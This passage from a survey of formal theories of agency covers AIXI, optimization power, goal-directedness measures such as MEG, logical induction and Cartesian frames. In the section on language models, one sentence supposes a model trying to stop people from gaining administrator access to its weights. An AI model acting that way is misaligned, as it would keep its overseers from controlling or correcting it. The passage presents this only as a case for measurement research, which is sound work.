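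The same choice of machine is harmless in prediction, because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, and a bad machine causes only a limited number of errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes that, for this reason, there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. Extra exploration helps the agent, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, but Leike and Hutter warn that an agent that explores enough to succeed everywhere must also try things it expects to be disastrous. Exploration does not fix the measure, which still gives different rankings on different machines.

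Allowing only natural machines may not help, because the machines in these proofs are close to ordinary ones. With a threshold of 1%, the machine that frightens AIXI needs only about seven extra bits to run any program written for the original. Markus Müller looked for a natural machine by asking which ones the others can imitate with the shortest programs, and proved that this method gives no answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor itself as a reason for the weights.

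Universal intelligence therefore fails the test of stability, which computability passes. The halting theorem is true of every universal machine, whereas a statement that one agent is more intelligent than another is usually true of some machines and false of others. Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory. Hutter had proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal on any machine, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property had been proposed as a way around the relativity, but Leike and Hutter proved that every policy has it, because for any rival there is some environment that gives the rival less reward at the first point where the two differ.

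### Optimization in bits

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a much simpler quantity in a blog post. Optimization power depends on how unlikely it was that things would turn out so well by default. If x is the outcome that a system achieved, then

OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x),

where a baseline supplies the probabilities and a preference ordering determines what counts as good. An outcome among the best 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, because 1,024 = 2^10.

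For example, suppose a room has ten lamps, each equally likely to be on or off if no one intervenes. Someone wants as many lamps on as possible and gets all ten on. Only one of the 1,024 combinations is that good, so the score is 10 bits. With nine lamps on, eleven combinations are at least as good, and the score is about 6.5 bits.

The score for the same ten lit lamps depends on the baseline and on what the person wants, so an observer who sees only the lamps cannot work it out. If each lamp would have been on 90% of the time anyway, all ten would have been on 35% of the time, and the score falls to 1.5 bits. If each lamp is equally likely to be on or off, but the person only cares whether at least half are on, 638 of the 1,024 combinations are good enough and the score is 0.7 bits. If the person wanted darkness, the score is zero. Luck can also raise the score. When outcomes vary continuously,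 the baseline process itself scores about 1.4 bits on average, without optimizing anything.

Yudkowsky offered a definition but no theorems, though an earlier theorem gives a sharp limit on a related quantity. In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that a controller can reduce the entropy of a system by at most the amount a blind controller could, plus the information it gathers about the system. Suppose someone can flip any of the ten switches but sees only three of the lamps. Flipping an unseen lamp leaves it as likely to be on as before, so the person can only make sure that the three visible lamps are on. This reduces the entropy by 3 bits, which equals the information gathered. If only those three lamps matter, Yudkowsky's formula also gives 3 bits. The theorem thus connects optimization to Shannon's theory. But entropy measures only how predictable the outcome is, so a controller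 that always turned those three lamps off would reduce it by just as much.

### Targets, and what a measure cannot do

In 2020 Alex Flint defined an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations towards a small set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. This does not require a preference ordering. A ball in a bowl meets the definition, and so does a building site, where the house still goes up if a storm knocks down a wall. The definition is close to the mathematical concept of an attractor, and Lyapunov's methods for proving stability already apply to many such systems.

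Flint's definition applies to a whole system. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that it leaves open which part is the agent and which is the environment. Flint suggested looking for a part, such as the architect's plans, that someone could change to redirect the system towards a different target. But changing almost any part of a system changes where it ends up, as moving the bowl changes where the ball comes to rest.

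In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked what anyone should want from a measure of optimization. They listed desirable properties and showed that some of them cannot hold together. A short argument shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose that the score depends on a utility function, and that

- multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference, since the unit is arbitrary;
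- the score is zero if the utility function is indifferent between all outcomes;
- a tiny change in the utilities makes only a tiny change in the score.

If a measure doesn't depend on the unit of utility, varies continuously with the utilities, and gives complete indifference a score of zero, then it gives every system a score of zero. Halving a utility function repeatedly leaves the score unchanged, because only the unit changes. But the utilities approach complete indifference, so the score must also approach zero, which is possible only if it was zero from the start. A designer therefore has to give up one of the three properties, although they sound so harmless that most people would ask for all of them if they hadn't seen the proof.

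### Agent or device

The other measures start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that it makes sense to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. A device is a rule that links inputs directly to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a policy that usually takes the best action for that goal. The observer gives a prior weight to each possible device and to each possible agent, and works out how probable each group as a whole makes the observed behaviour. If M_d and M_g are these two probabilities and the observer starts out undecided, then

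P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than as something that wants to reach the ground, because that goal doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description "heat when it is too cold" and the agent description "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally short. The network that picked moves in the Go program AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent that wants to win at Go than as a device, which would take an enormous list of numbers.

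The formula was tested on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle chooses its move based on its last move and what is in front of it, which allows about 280 trillion rules. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the moves, so the lower number marks the better description.

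| Behaviour of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The odds that the triangle is an agent are about 940 to 1 when it goes straight to a balloon, and below one in 200 million when it runs in circles. A wasteful route to a second balloon gives higher odds, about 98,000 to 1, because that balloon is so hard to reach that getting there at all is strong evidence of agency. This matches how people judge a clumsy but determined animal.

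In another trial the triangle headed for one balloon but, before reaching it, turned towards another. Its path scored 64.5 when modelled as a device and 92.1 when modelled as an agent with one fixed goal. Lower scores mean a better fit, so the formula would have classified the triangle as a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score for the same path fell to 30.3, and the formula classified the triangle as an agent with near certainty.

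They also considered a version that covers all computable devices and weights them by program length, as Legg and Hutter weighted environments. In this version, the evidence for agency can never exceed a fixed amount, however long someone watches. One of the programs is a general planner, and adding a goal to it gives a device that behaves exactly like the agent. The planner's length, which is the same for every goal, sets the limit. They suggested penalizing slow programs as well as long ones, since planning takes time.

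### Would it act differently?

A stone that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the flow as well as any agent could, so, as Kenton and colleagues point out, a test based only on what a system does may mistake it for an agent. A test based on compression also reveals little about a system that makes a single yes-or-no decision, because the description of that decision cannot be made shorter. Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The stone fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

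In their example, a mouse on the middle of three squares can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and going left gets it 30% of the time. An experimenter then changes the odds so that the cheese is on the left 90% of the time, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice. If the mouse now goes left, its decision rule responds to where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter can test in the same way whether the rule responds to the ice.

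"Discovering Agents" adds a second layer to Pearl's causal diagrams. Each ordinary variable gets a "mechanism" variable that describes how it depends on its parents. In the paper's example of a mouse on ice, the mechanisms include the slipperiness of the ice and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Arrows between mechanisms show which ones adapt to which others. One algorithm recovers this diagram from experiments, another uses it to identify which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve, and a third converts the result back into the mechanism diagram. The paper's theorems show that each algorithm is correct under stated assumptions. Under those assumptions, experiments alone can find an agent without the user saying in advance where it is.

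Some of the results are odd. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but a thermostat together with its designers is one, since they would have built it differently. Likewise, a program that has finished learning is usually not an agent, because its policy can no longer change, but the training process that produced it is. Kenton and colleagues regard it as an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A language model is a harder case because its weights are fixed after training, yet it may respond sensibly when told that the rules have changed. Whether it is an agent depends on what one counts as its policy.

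*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of AI systems that act alongside people on a version of this definition. A paper that shares two authors with the one that introduced the definition raises a serious objection to it.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) noticed in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that a causal diagram of the mouse can include or omit the extra layer of mechanism variables. The algorithm in *Discovering Agents* finds an agent in one version and none in the other, though both describe the same causal facts. The 2024 paper's measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), uses an ordinary causal diagram and gives a number instead of a yes or no.

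MEG compares a system's behaviour with what a goal would predict, allowing for imperfect pursuit of the goal. For each level of success, it takes the most random policy that achieves that level, so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. For a single decision, this policy chooses option d with a probability proportional to exp(β × the expected utility of d). The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy approaches perfection. If π_β is this policy and the system has n options for each decision D, then

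MEG = max_β E[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ],

where E is the average over what the system really does. The score is the amount by which the best version of the goal hypothesis out-predicts random guessing.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is log 2, which predicts exactly 80%. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, against log ½ = −0.69 for random guessing, so MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69, and so does a mouse that always avoids it, because consistent avoidance is equally unlikely to happen by chance.

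MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying the utilities by any number other than zero, or adding a constant, leaves MEG unchanged. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property. It gives the mouse that always gets the cheese an average log probability of −0.13, and doubling the utilities raises this to −0.018, so a change of units makes the mouse seem keener on cheese. But MEG's invariance also makes it jump at indifference, as the argument about halving shows. The 80% mouse scores 0.19 for a utility function that values cheese at a millionth of a unit, and zero for one that is indifferent to cheese.

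They also proved that MEG is zero for anything the system cannot influence. A less obvious theorem concerns instrumental goals. If the variables S d-separate a system's decisions from a later target T, the system is at least as goal-directed towards S as towards T. Any utility function on T yields one on S, which assigns to each value of S the expected utility of T given that value. Since S carries all the influence of the decisions on T, every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the goal on S predicts behaviour equally well. An agent goal-directed towards the state of the world next week must therefore be at least as goal-directed towards the state of the world tomorrow, so an observer doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of goal-directedness.

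Their experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. Measured against the true reward, the optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when the goal region ran for four squares along the top row and back column, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that success was deliberate. When the researchers used a small neural network to search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, the scores were 34.3 and 35.4. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the larger goal, so a narrower goal explained its moves better than the one it had been given.

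Another experiment replaced some of the optimal moves with random ones. When 10% of the moves were random, the score against the true reward was only 2.4, though the best-fitting utility function still scored 26.1. This is probably because MEG compares a policy with the most random policy that earns the same reward. Random steps next to a cliff lose a lot of reward, so MEG compares an agent that usually moves well with a much less competent one. Someone using MEG to look for dangerous goals would get a low score for a system that pursues its goal well but sometimes makes serious mistakes, unless they also searched over other utility functions.

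### Relative to a frame

MEG avoids the trivial result that every system maximizes something by leaving the system's own actions out of the target variables. If they are included, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The user must therefore choose the variables, and MacDermott and colleagues say that the score depends heavily on this choice. If the system pursues something those variables don't capture, the score may be misleadingly low.

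Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be considered objective, and that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. Some of their examples are weaker objections to these measures than they look. In one, a mouse is on a grid without cheese, and in another, a mouse falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. They argue correctly that random and optimal behaviour are then indistinguishable, but MEG is zero in both cases, which seems right.

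Their argument about granularity is better. A player who wants to win a tennis match and one who wants to win it by a certain margin may behave identically in every observed match. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry. Someone has to decide which description to test, and behaviour alone may not distinguish them. They also point out that two mice responding to each other's choices create a loop, which ordinary causal diagrams forbid. Game theory has diagrams for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

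David Abel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, made a more general argument in *Agency is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They considered four properties that philosophers and biologists have thought essential to agency: having a boundary with one's surroundings, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting to experience. They argued that whether a system has any of these depends on a reference frame that somebody has to supply. For the thermostat, the choice of frame determines whether its designers are inside the boundary.

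A concept that is relative to a frame can still be useful. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track, but once the frame is stated, the speed has a definite value that other people can check. Orseau and colleagues took this view from the start, and called their definition of agency relative in the title of their paper. MEG is equally definite once someone has chosen the variables, just as the do-calculus gives one answer for each causal diagram.

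Two people who measure the passenger's speed from different frames can convert one answer into the other, so their disagreement is harmless. Agency measures have only a few such conversion rules. Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant between reference machines. MEG is the same for any two utility functions that differ only in scale, and the theorem about next week and tomorrow relates its scores for different targets. But no rule converts a ranking of agents on one reference machine into the ranking on another. No rule relates the triangle that may change its goal to the triangle that may not, or the mouse drawn with mechanism variables to the mouse drawn without them. More theorems like those MacDermott and colleagues proved would answer the sceptics better than another definition would.

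### Language models

The choice of frame becomes a practical matter with language models. Measuring a model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would be pointless, since the text is the model's action, so the researcher has to pick something the text affects, such as the files on a server. Rajcic and Søgaard give the example of a model that may be trying to stop people from getting administrator access to its weights. MEG would require running many different policies on that server and measuring the results. MacDermott and colleagues had tried it only on a small grid, with an ordinary laptop.

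A system can also do poorly because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. In 2025 Tom Everitt, a co-author of *Discovering Agents* and *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, and his colleagues developed a method to separate the two. They measured a model's abilities on small subtasks, calculated how well a system with those abilities could do on a larger task, and compared this with what the model achieved. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from blocks whose heights it must measure. If it measures and stacks accurately enough to build a tower of 80 centimetres but builds one of 60, it is not using all of its ability. Most of the models they tested from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of what their abilities allowed, and encouraging prompts made only a moderate difference.

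This measures how hard a model tries to do what someone asked. Much of the worry about AI concerns goals that nobody gave the system, and measuring those would require something like MEG's search over utility functions. Xu and Rivera instead trained classifiers on the internal activity of networks that had learned either from sparse rewards, such as one point for finishing, or from dense rewards given at every step. They assumed that sparse rewards produce more goal-directed systems. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that this method also does not determine where one goal ends and a more detailed one begins.

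Even a high MEG score describes a system's behaviour only in the situations where it was observed. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can have very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. They suggest combining their measure with the interventions in *Discovering Agents*, since a real goal should still predict behaviour when the surroundings change.

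## Agents inside their own world: logical induction and Cartesian frames, 2014 to 2021

Someone who measures goal-directedness has to decide which variables belong to the agent and which to its surroundings. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, has this division built in. It sends actions and receives observations and rewards, and nothing in the environment can change how it works. It also could not exist in any of the environments it considers, because they are all computable and AIXI is not. Real agents are part of the world they act on. A brain or a computer can break, and it obeys the same physics as everything around it.

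In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe the difference through two characters. Alexei plays a video game, and his only contact with it is through the screen and the buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head and never needs to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world and is part of it. She has no fixed list of inputs and outputs. She is smaller than the world, so she can't store a complete model of it, let alone start with every possible world and rule some out. She can reason about herself and change herself, perhaps for the worse. She is made of parts, some of which may come to work against the rest. Demski and Garrabrant thought they understood in theory how agents like Alexei work, but not how agents like Emmy do. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose 2014 research agenda had already listed several of these problems.

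### Why an agent might take five dollars instead of ten

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. Alexei would compare what he gets from each button and press the better one. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which bill it will take. It then has to work out what would happen if it took the other bill, which it provably won't do.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must choose between $5 and $10. It searches for a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0." It takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. Surprisingly, the statement is provable, so the program wrongly takes the $5.

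1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the program gets $5. The second half is true as well, because in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and the program doesn't take the $10.
3. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the program can prove this by examining its own code.
4. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P itself.

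So if the program searches for long enough, it finds a proof of P and takes the $5. Searching longer doesn't correct the mistake, because taking the $5 makes P true.

The difficulty remains when the agent reasons with probabilities. To calculate the probability of an outcome given an action, the agent divides the probability of both occurring by the probability of the action, which is zero if the agent is certain that it won't take it. If the agent has some doubt about its own hardware, it can do the division, but the answer may still be absurd. An agent that almost always turns left may believe that it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, and keeps turning left for that reason alone.

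### Certainty about digits that nobody has calculated

*Embedded Agency* also discusses the open problem of how to combine logic with probability, which is much older than the idea of an embedded agent. In ordinary probability theory, if B follows from A, then B is at least as probable as A. Every mathematical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain of that digit, whether or not they have calculated it. I. J. Good recognized the problem in 1950, and in 1967 both Savage and Ian Hacking proposed conditions that a solution should meet.

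Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues collected 17 such requirements from the literature in *Logical Induction* (2016). They trace to Carnap the requirement that a reasoner should hold extreme beliefs only about statements that someone has proved or refuted. They designed their own method to meet only two of the 17: it had to be computable, and no one with limited computing time should be able to win unlimited money by betting against it. They then proved that ten more follow.

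### Prices that no trader can beat

A reasoner's probabilities can be treated as the prices at which it will buy or sell shares in mathematical statements, where a share pays $1 if its statement is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 75 cents on day n then means a probability of 75% on that day. Each day, something like a community of mathematicians adds proved theorems to a public list.

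A trader is a rule that produces a set of orders for each day. The orders may depend on all prices up to and including that day's, but only continuously, so a small enough change in a price causes only a small change in the orders. A trader is efficient if the time needed to write the orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

A trader's holdings on a given day have a value under each way of labelling statements true or false that fits the theorems listed so far and the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days and labellings, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it.

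Suppose a market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 10, the trader is down at most $4.50 before then. From day 10 on, every share is certainly worth $1, and the trader's profit grows by 50 cents a day without limit. A trader can also profit from statements that have no proof or refutation. If φ and ψ are two such statements but "φ or ψ" is a theorem, ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 and are worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling.

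Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, for every such list of theorems, a computable market meets the criterion. This is possible because each trader's purchases and sales must vary continuously with prices. Suppose a statement says "the price of this statement is below 50 cents". If its price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and underpriced. Otherwise it is false and overpriced. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at every price. A continuous trader who buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. The market combines the efficient traders into one large trader, adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing.

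### What follows from the criterion

Logical induction has many consequences because most of the proofs take the same form. One assumes that the prices lack some good property and describes a trader who could exploit its absence.

- **Prices settle down.** If the price of a statement kept moving between below 40 cents and above 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than 40.
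- **In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability.** Theorems approach a price of $1 and refutable statements approach zero. If φ and ψ can't both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of theirs, since otherwise a trader could buy the cheaper side and sell the dearer.
- **Prices run ahead of proof.** Take a sequence of theorems that a computer can write down quickly but that have very long proofs. The price of the n-th theorem on day n approaches $1. If it fell below 90 cents again and again, a trader could buy one share each time, wait for the proof, collect at least 10 cents and repeat.

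A program that always prints 0, 1 or 2 illustrates the third result. Suppose nobody can prove that it always does so, and that it takes a very long time to run on large inputs. The statement "the program prints 0, 1 or 2 on input n" is quick to write down, so from some point on its price on day n is close to $1, long before anyone could finish the run. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

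If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. When a computer can efficiently list programs that stop, the prices come to reflect this. For efficiently listed programs that never stop, the prices only come to reflect that they will run for a very long time, as one would expect given the halting theorem. The market also puts nearly accurate prices on statements about its own prices. Gödel and others had shown in the 1930s that formal proof systems can't have strong forms of trust in themselves, but a market that meets the criterion trusts its future prices more than its present ones.

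### How far the result reaches

Garrabrant and colleagues answered a question that others had been asking in print since 1950. They also pointed out a limit on any answer. One of the 17 requirements is that a reasoner who has seen every instance of a general statement should become certain of it. No computable method can do this and also have beliefs that are consistent in the limit, so nobody could have met all 17. The result is also fairly stable. A stricter definition of an efficient trader gives a weaker reasoner that needs less computing time, and the theorems change to match.

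The greatest weakness is that all the theorems concern the long run. Changing a market's prices on any finite number of days never stops it from meeting the criterion, so the criterion allows any prices for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues called their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and in a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they presented it as a partial solution. The algorithm wastes computing time and can't focus on the statements that matter for a decision. *Embedded Agency* still listed combining logic and probability as a major open problem in 2019, although Garrabrant co-wrote it.

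A logical inductor has beliefs but no goals or actions, so it is not an agent. The most direct reuse of logical induction, *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, tries to add them. It covers an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Each competing hypothesis recommends a choice and attaches a promised reward to it. The agent must keep testing hypotheses whose promised reward exceeds what it has been getting, and follow those that deliver the promised reward. The definition of good reasoning thus led to a definition of good choice, though Demski belonged to the same small circle as the inventors of logical induction.

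### Cartesian frames

In October 2020 Garrabrant turned to the boundary between agent and environment. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of a series of online posts, he proposed to treat the boundary as one of many ways to divide the same world. He hoped to derive inputs, outputs and time from a simpler structure instead of assuming them.

A Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a world to each pair of options. It is easiest to picture as a table. For example, the agent might be a person deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the environment's options might be rain and sun.

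| Agent's option | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Someone who has to decide without knowing the weather has only the first two rows. Someone who knows it has all four. A fact about the world, such as "the person has an umbrella", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. There are four definitions:

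- The agent can ensure S if some row lies entirely inside S.
- It can prevent S if some row lies entirely outside S.
- It controls S if it can do both.
- It observes S if, for any two rows a₀ and a₁, there is a row that matches a₀ wherever its own outcome is in S and matches a₁ wherever its own outcome is outside S.

Observing a fact therefore means being able to act on it in any way one likes. With two rows, the person controls whether they have an umbrella but can't observe rain, because no row stands for "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none". With four rows, they observe rain and control whether the umbrella matches the weather.

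The slides *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant 2020) add a third column to the table, in which a meteor destroys the earth before the person is born. Every row gives the same world in that column. The person now controls nothing, since no row can guarantee an umbrella, but they can still ensure "umbrella or meteor". By the definition, they also count as observing the meteor, although they don't exist when it falls, because their choice of row makes no difference in that case.

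### Why nobody controls what they observe

If the environment has at least one option, no fact is both controlled and observed. The proof takes a few lines.

1. Suppose that an agent controls and observes S. Because it controls S, there is a row a₁ entirely inside S and a row a₀ entirely outside S.
2. Because it observes S, there is a row a that copies a₀ where a's outcome is in S and copies a₁ where a's outcome is outside S.
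3. Take any column. If a's outcome there is in S, it equals the outcome of a₀, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it equals the outcome of a₁, which is inside S.

Both cases are contradictory. Row a is a policy of making S false if it is true and true if it is false, much as the program D in the halting argument stops if and only if it doesn't. Logical induction avoids this kind of contradiction by requiring traders to respond continuously, but a row in a frame can switch abruptly.

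The halting argument has to construct the self-defeating object D, whereas the definition of observing in a frame already requires a row for every conditional policy, including the self-defeating one. The frame theorem therefore follows much more directly from its definition, and it rules out nothing that anyone had been looking for.

The result that an agent can't both control and observe the same fact still tells us something about the definitions. People ordinarily both control and see their own hands, but "observe" here means knowing a fact in time to react to it freely. An all-powerful agent, whose environment has only one option, observes nothing that could turn out either way, while a powerless bystander with only one option observes everything, since there is only one way to react. Garrabrant took this as a hint of time, because whatever an agent observes has to be settled before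 whatever it controls. In chess, for example, Alice can't observe Bob's first move if her options are plans for the whole game, since her own first move comes before it. If her first move is treated as part of the environment instead, the Alice who decides the rest of the game can observe Bob's first move.

The theorem holds for every frame, so people who draw the boundary in different places can all accept it. But what an agent observes also depends on how finely one describes the world. The person with two rows doesn't observe rain. If the description mentions only the weather and not umbrellas, their two rows become identical, every conditional policy exists trivially, and they do observe rain. Garrabrant discussed this dependence and saw it as a reason to have a theory that can move between descriptions.

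### Subagents

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, presented part of the theory to philosophers. They considered the treatment of subagents its most interesting feature, and distinguished two kinds:

- An additive subagent faces the same environment with fewer options. Someone who knows the weather but commits to ignoring it keeps only the first two rows of the umbrella table.
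- A multiplicative subagent is like a member of a team. Suppose that Ann decides about an umbrella and Ben about a hat. As a team they have four rows, and the weather gives two columns. For Ann alone there are two rows, and Ben's choice joins the weather to make four columns. Both tables contain the same eight worlds.

"Cartesian Frames" proves that every subagent can be obtained in two steps. The larger agent first gives up some of its options, and what remains is then treated as a team with the smaller agent as a member. Frames combine what the members of a group are able to do, whereas economists and philosophers who study groups usually ask how to combine preferences. In a frame, a group may have options that none of its members has.

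Mathematicians had studied these tables since the 1970s as Chu spaces, so Garrabrant could use a developed theory, including its close link to linear logic. His own contribution was mainly to interpret it in terms of agents. A map from one frame to another consists of a function from the first agent's options to the second's and a function from the second environment's options back to the first's. For any option of the first agent and any option of the second environment, translating either one must lead to the same world. If such a map exists, the second agent is at least as strong as the first. Swapping rows and columns gives another frame, so nothing in the mathematics marks one side as the agent.

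Readers found mistakes in the mathematics. In *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, Garrabrant (2020) claimed that an agent with the combined options of two others controls exactly the facts that at least one of them controls. Ramana Kumar gave a counterexample in the comments. A lamp example shows why the claim fails. If one person can switch the lamp on or leave it to chance, and another can switch it off or leave it to chance, neither controls the lamp, but someone with the options of both does.

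### Who has used frames

Rohin Shah recommended Cartesian frames in the Alignment Newsletter because they let people compare different ways of drawing the boundary around an agent. He also warned readers not to expect a result that finds agents inside a neural network. He gave the example of a frame in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. This frame is valid, so the fact that a system has a frame is not evidence that it is an agent. In 2021 Stuart Armstrong related frames to a formalism of his own, and another reader worked on formalizing the results in higher-order logic.

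Luke Marks has gone further in applying Cartesian frames, though he has reused their vocabulary more than their results. His *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) treats a language model as a simulator of many possible characters. To represent worlds with many agents, he gave the frame's table one dimension for each agent. He kept Garrabrant's definitions of controlling and observing, and added a weaker notion for facts that an agent can bring about with some level of certainty if the others behave in particular ways. But he replaced the operations on frames, where most of the theorems are, with simpler notation. His main negative conclusion, that no inspection of design can prove that one simulated character's goals match another's, rests on Löb's theorem.

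Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild likewise said they wanted to give philosophers a set of tools. They listed problems where these might help, such as Savage's question of when the best act in a simplified description of a problem remains the best in a fuller one, but did not claim to have answered it. Frames as they stood contained no probabilities, so one could not yet state within them that an agent maximizes expected utility.

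### Finite factored sets

Garrabrant's next theory, finite factored sets, was directly about time. The AXRP podcast episode *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021) introduces it with a chess player whose move depends on a guess about the opponent's next move, which depends on the player's move. Garrabrant aimed to describe such dependencies without first assuming a concept of belief or agency.

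Suppose someone has many pairs of coin results, each an original record and a copy that is sometimes wrong, but has forgotten which column is the original. Call the columns X and Y. Each pair has four possible worlds, and three yes-or-no questions split them evenly: whether X is heads, whether Y is heads, and whether the two match. A factorization is a set of questions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one world. Any two of the three questions form a factorization, and so does the single question "Which world is it?", so four worlds have four factorizations. On slides for a talk, Garrabrant counted 61 for six worlds and 13,638,241 for twelve, but only one for any prime number. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not contain these counts.

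The questions in a factorization act as independent sources of the world. The history of a variable is the smallest set of these questions whose answers determine its value. Two variables are orthogonal if their histories share no questions, and one variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's.

The main result of *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), which Garrabrant calls the fundamental theorem, is that two variables are orthogonal given a third exactly when they are independent given the third in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Orthogonality plays the role that d-separation plays in Pearl's diagrams. In Pearl's framework the user supplies the variables, while here any way of grouping the worlds counts as a variable.

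In the coin example, suppose that X is heads 80% of the time and that 10% of the copies are wrong, whether X is heads or tails. Errors then affect 2.7% of the pairs in which Y is heads and 31% of those in which Y is tails. So "match" is independent of X but depends on Y. Barring a coincidence, the theorem lets us infer that the histories of X and "match" have nothing in common. Since Y and "match" together determine X, everything in X's history is in the history of Y or of "match". None of it is in the history of "match", so all of it is in Y's. Y's history is larger than X's, because it also shares something with the history of "match". X therefore comes before Y and must be the original.

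The result needs the proviso about coincidence, because if the original coin were exactly fair, errors would be equally common for both values of Y too, and nothing in the records would show which column came first. Inferring the direction of influence from data was also an old problem, and a method that Jonas Peters, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf published in 2010 gives the same answer in cases like this. Garrabrant's version has had some continued use, mostly by Garrabrant himself. In 2024 he and five co-authors published *Factored Space Models*, which generalizes the theorem and applies it to variables at different levels of abstraction.

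### The questions still waiting

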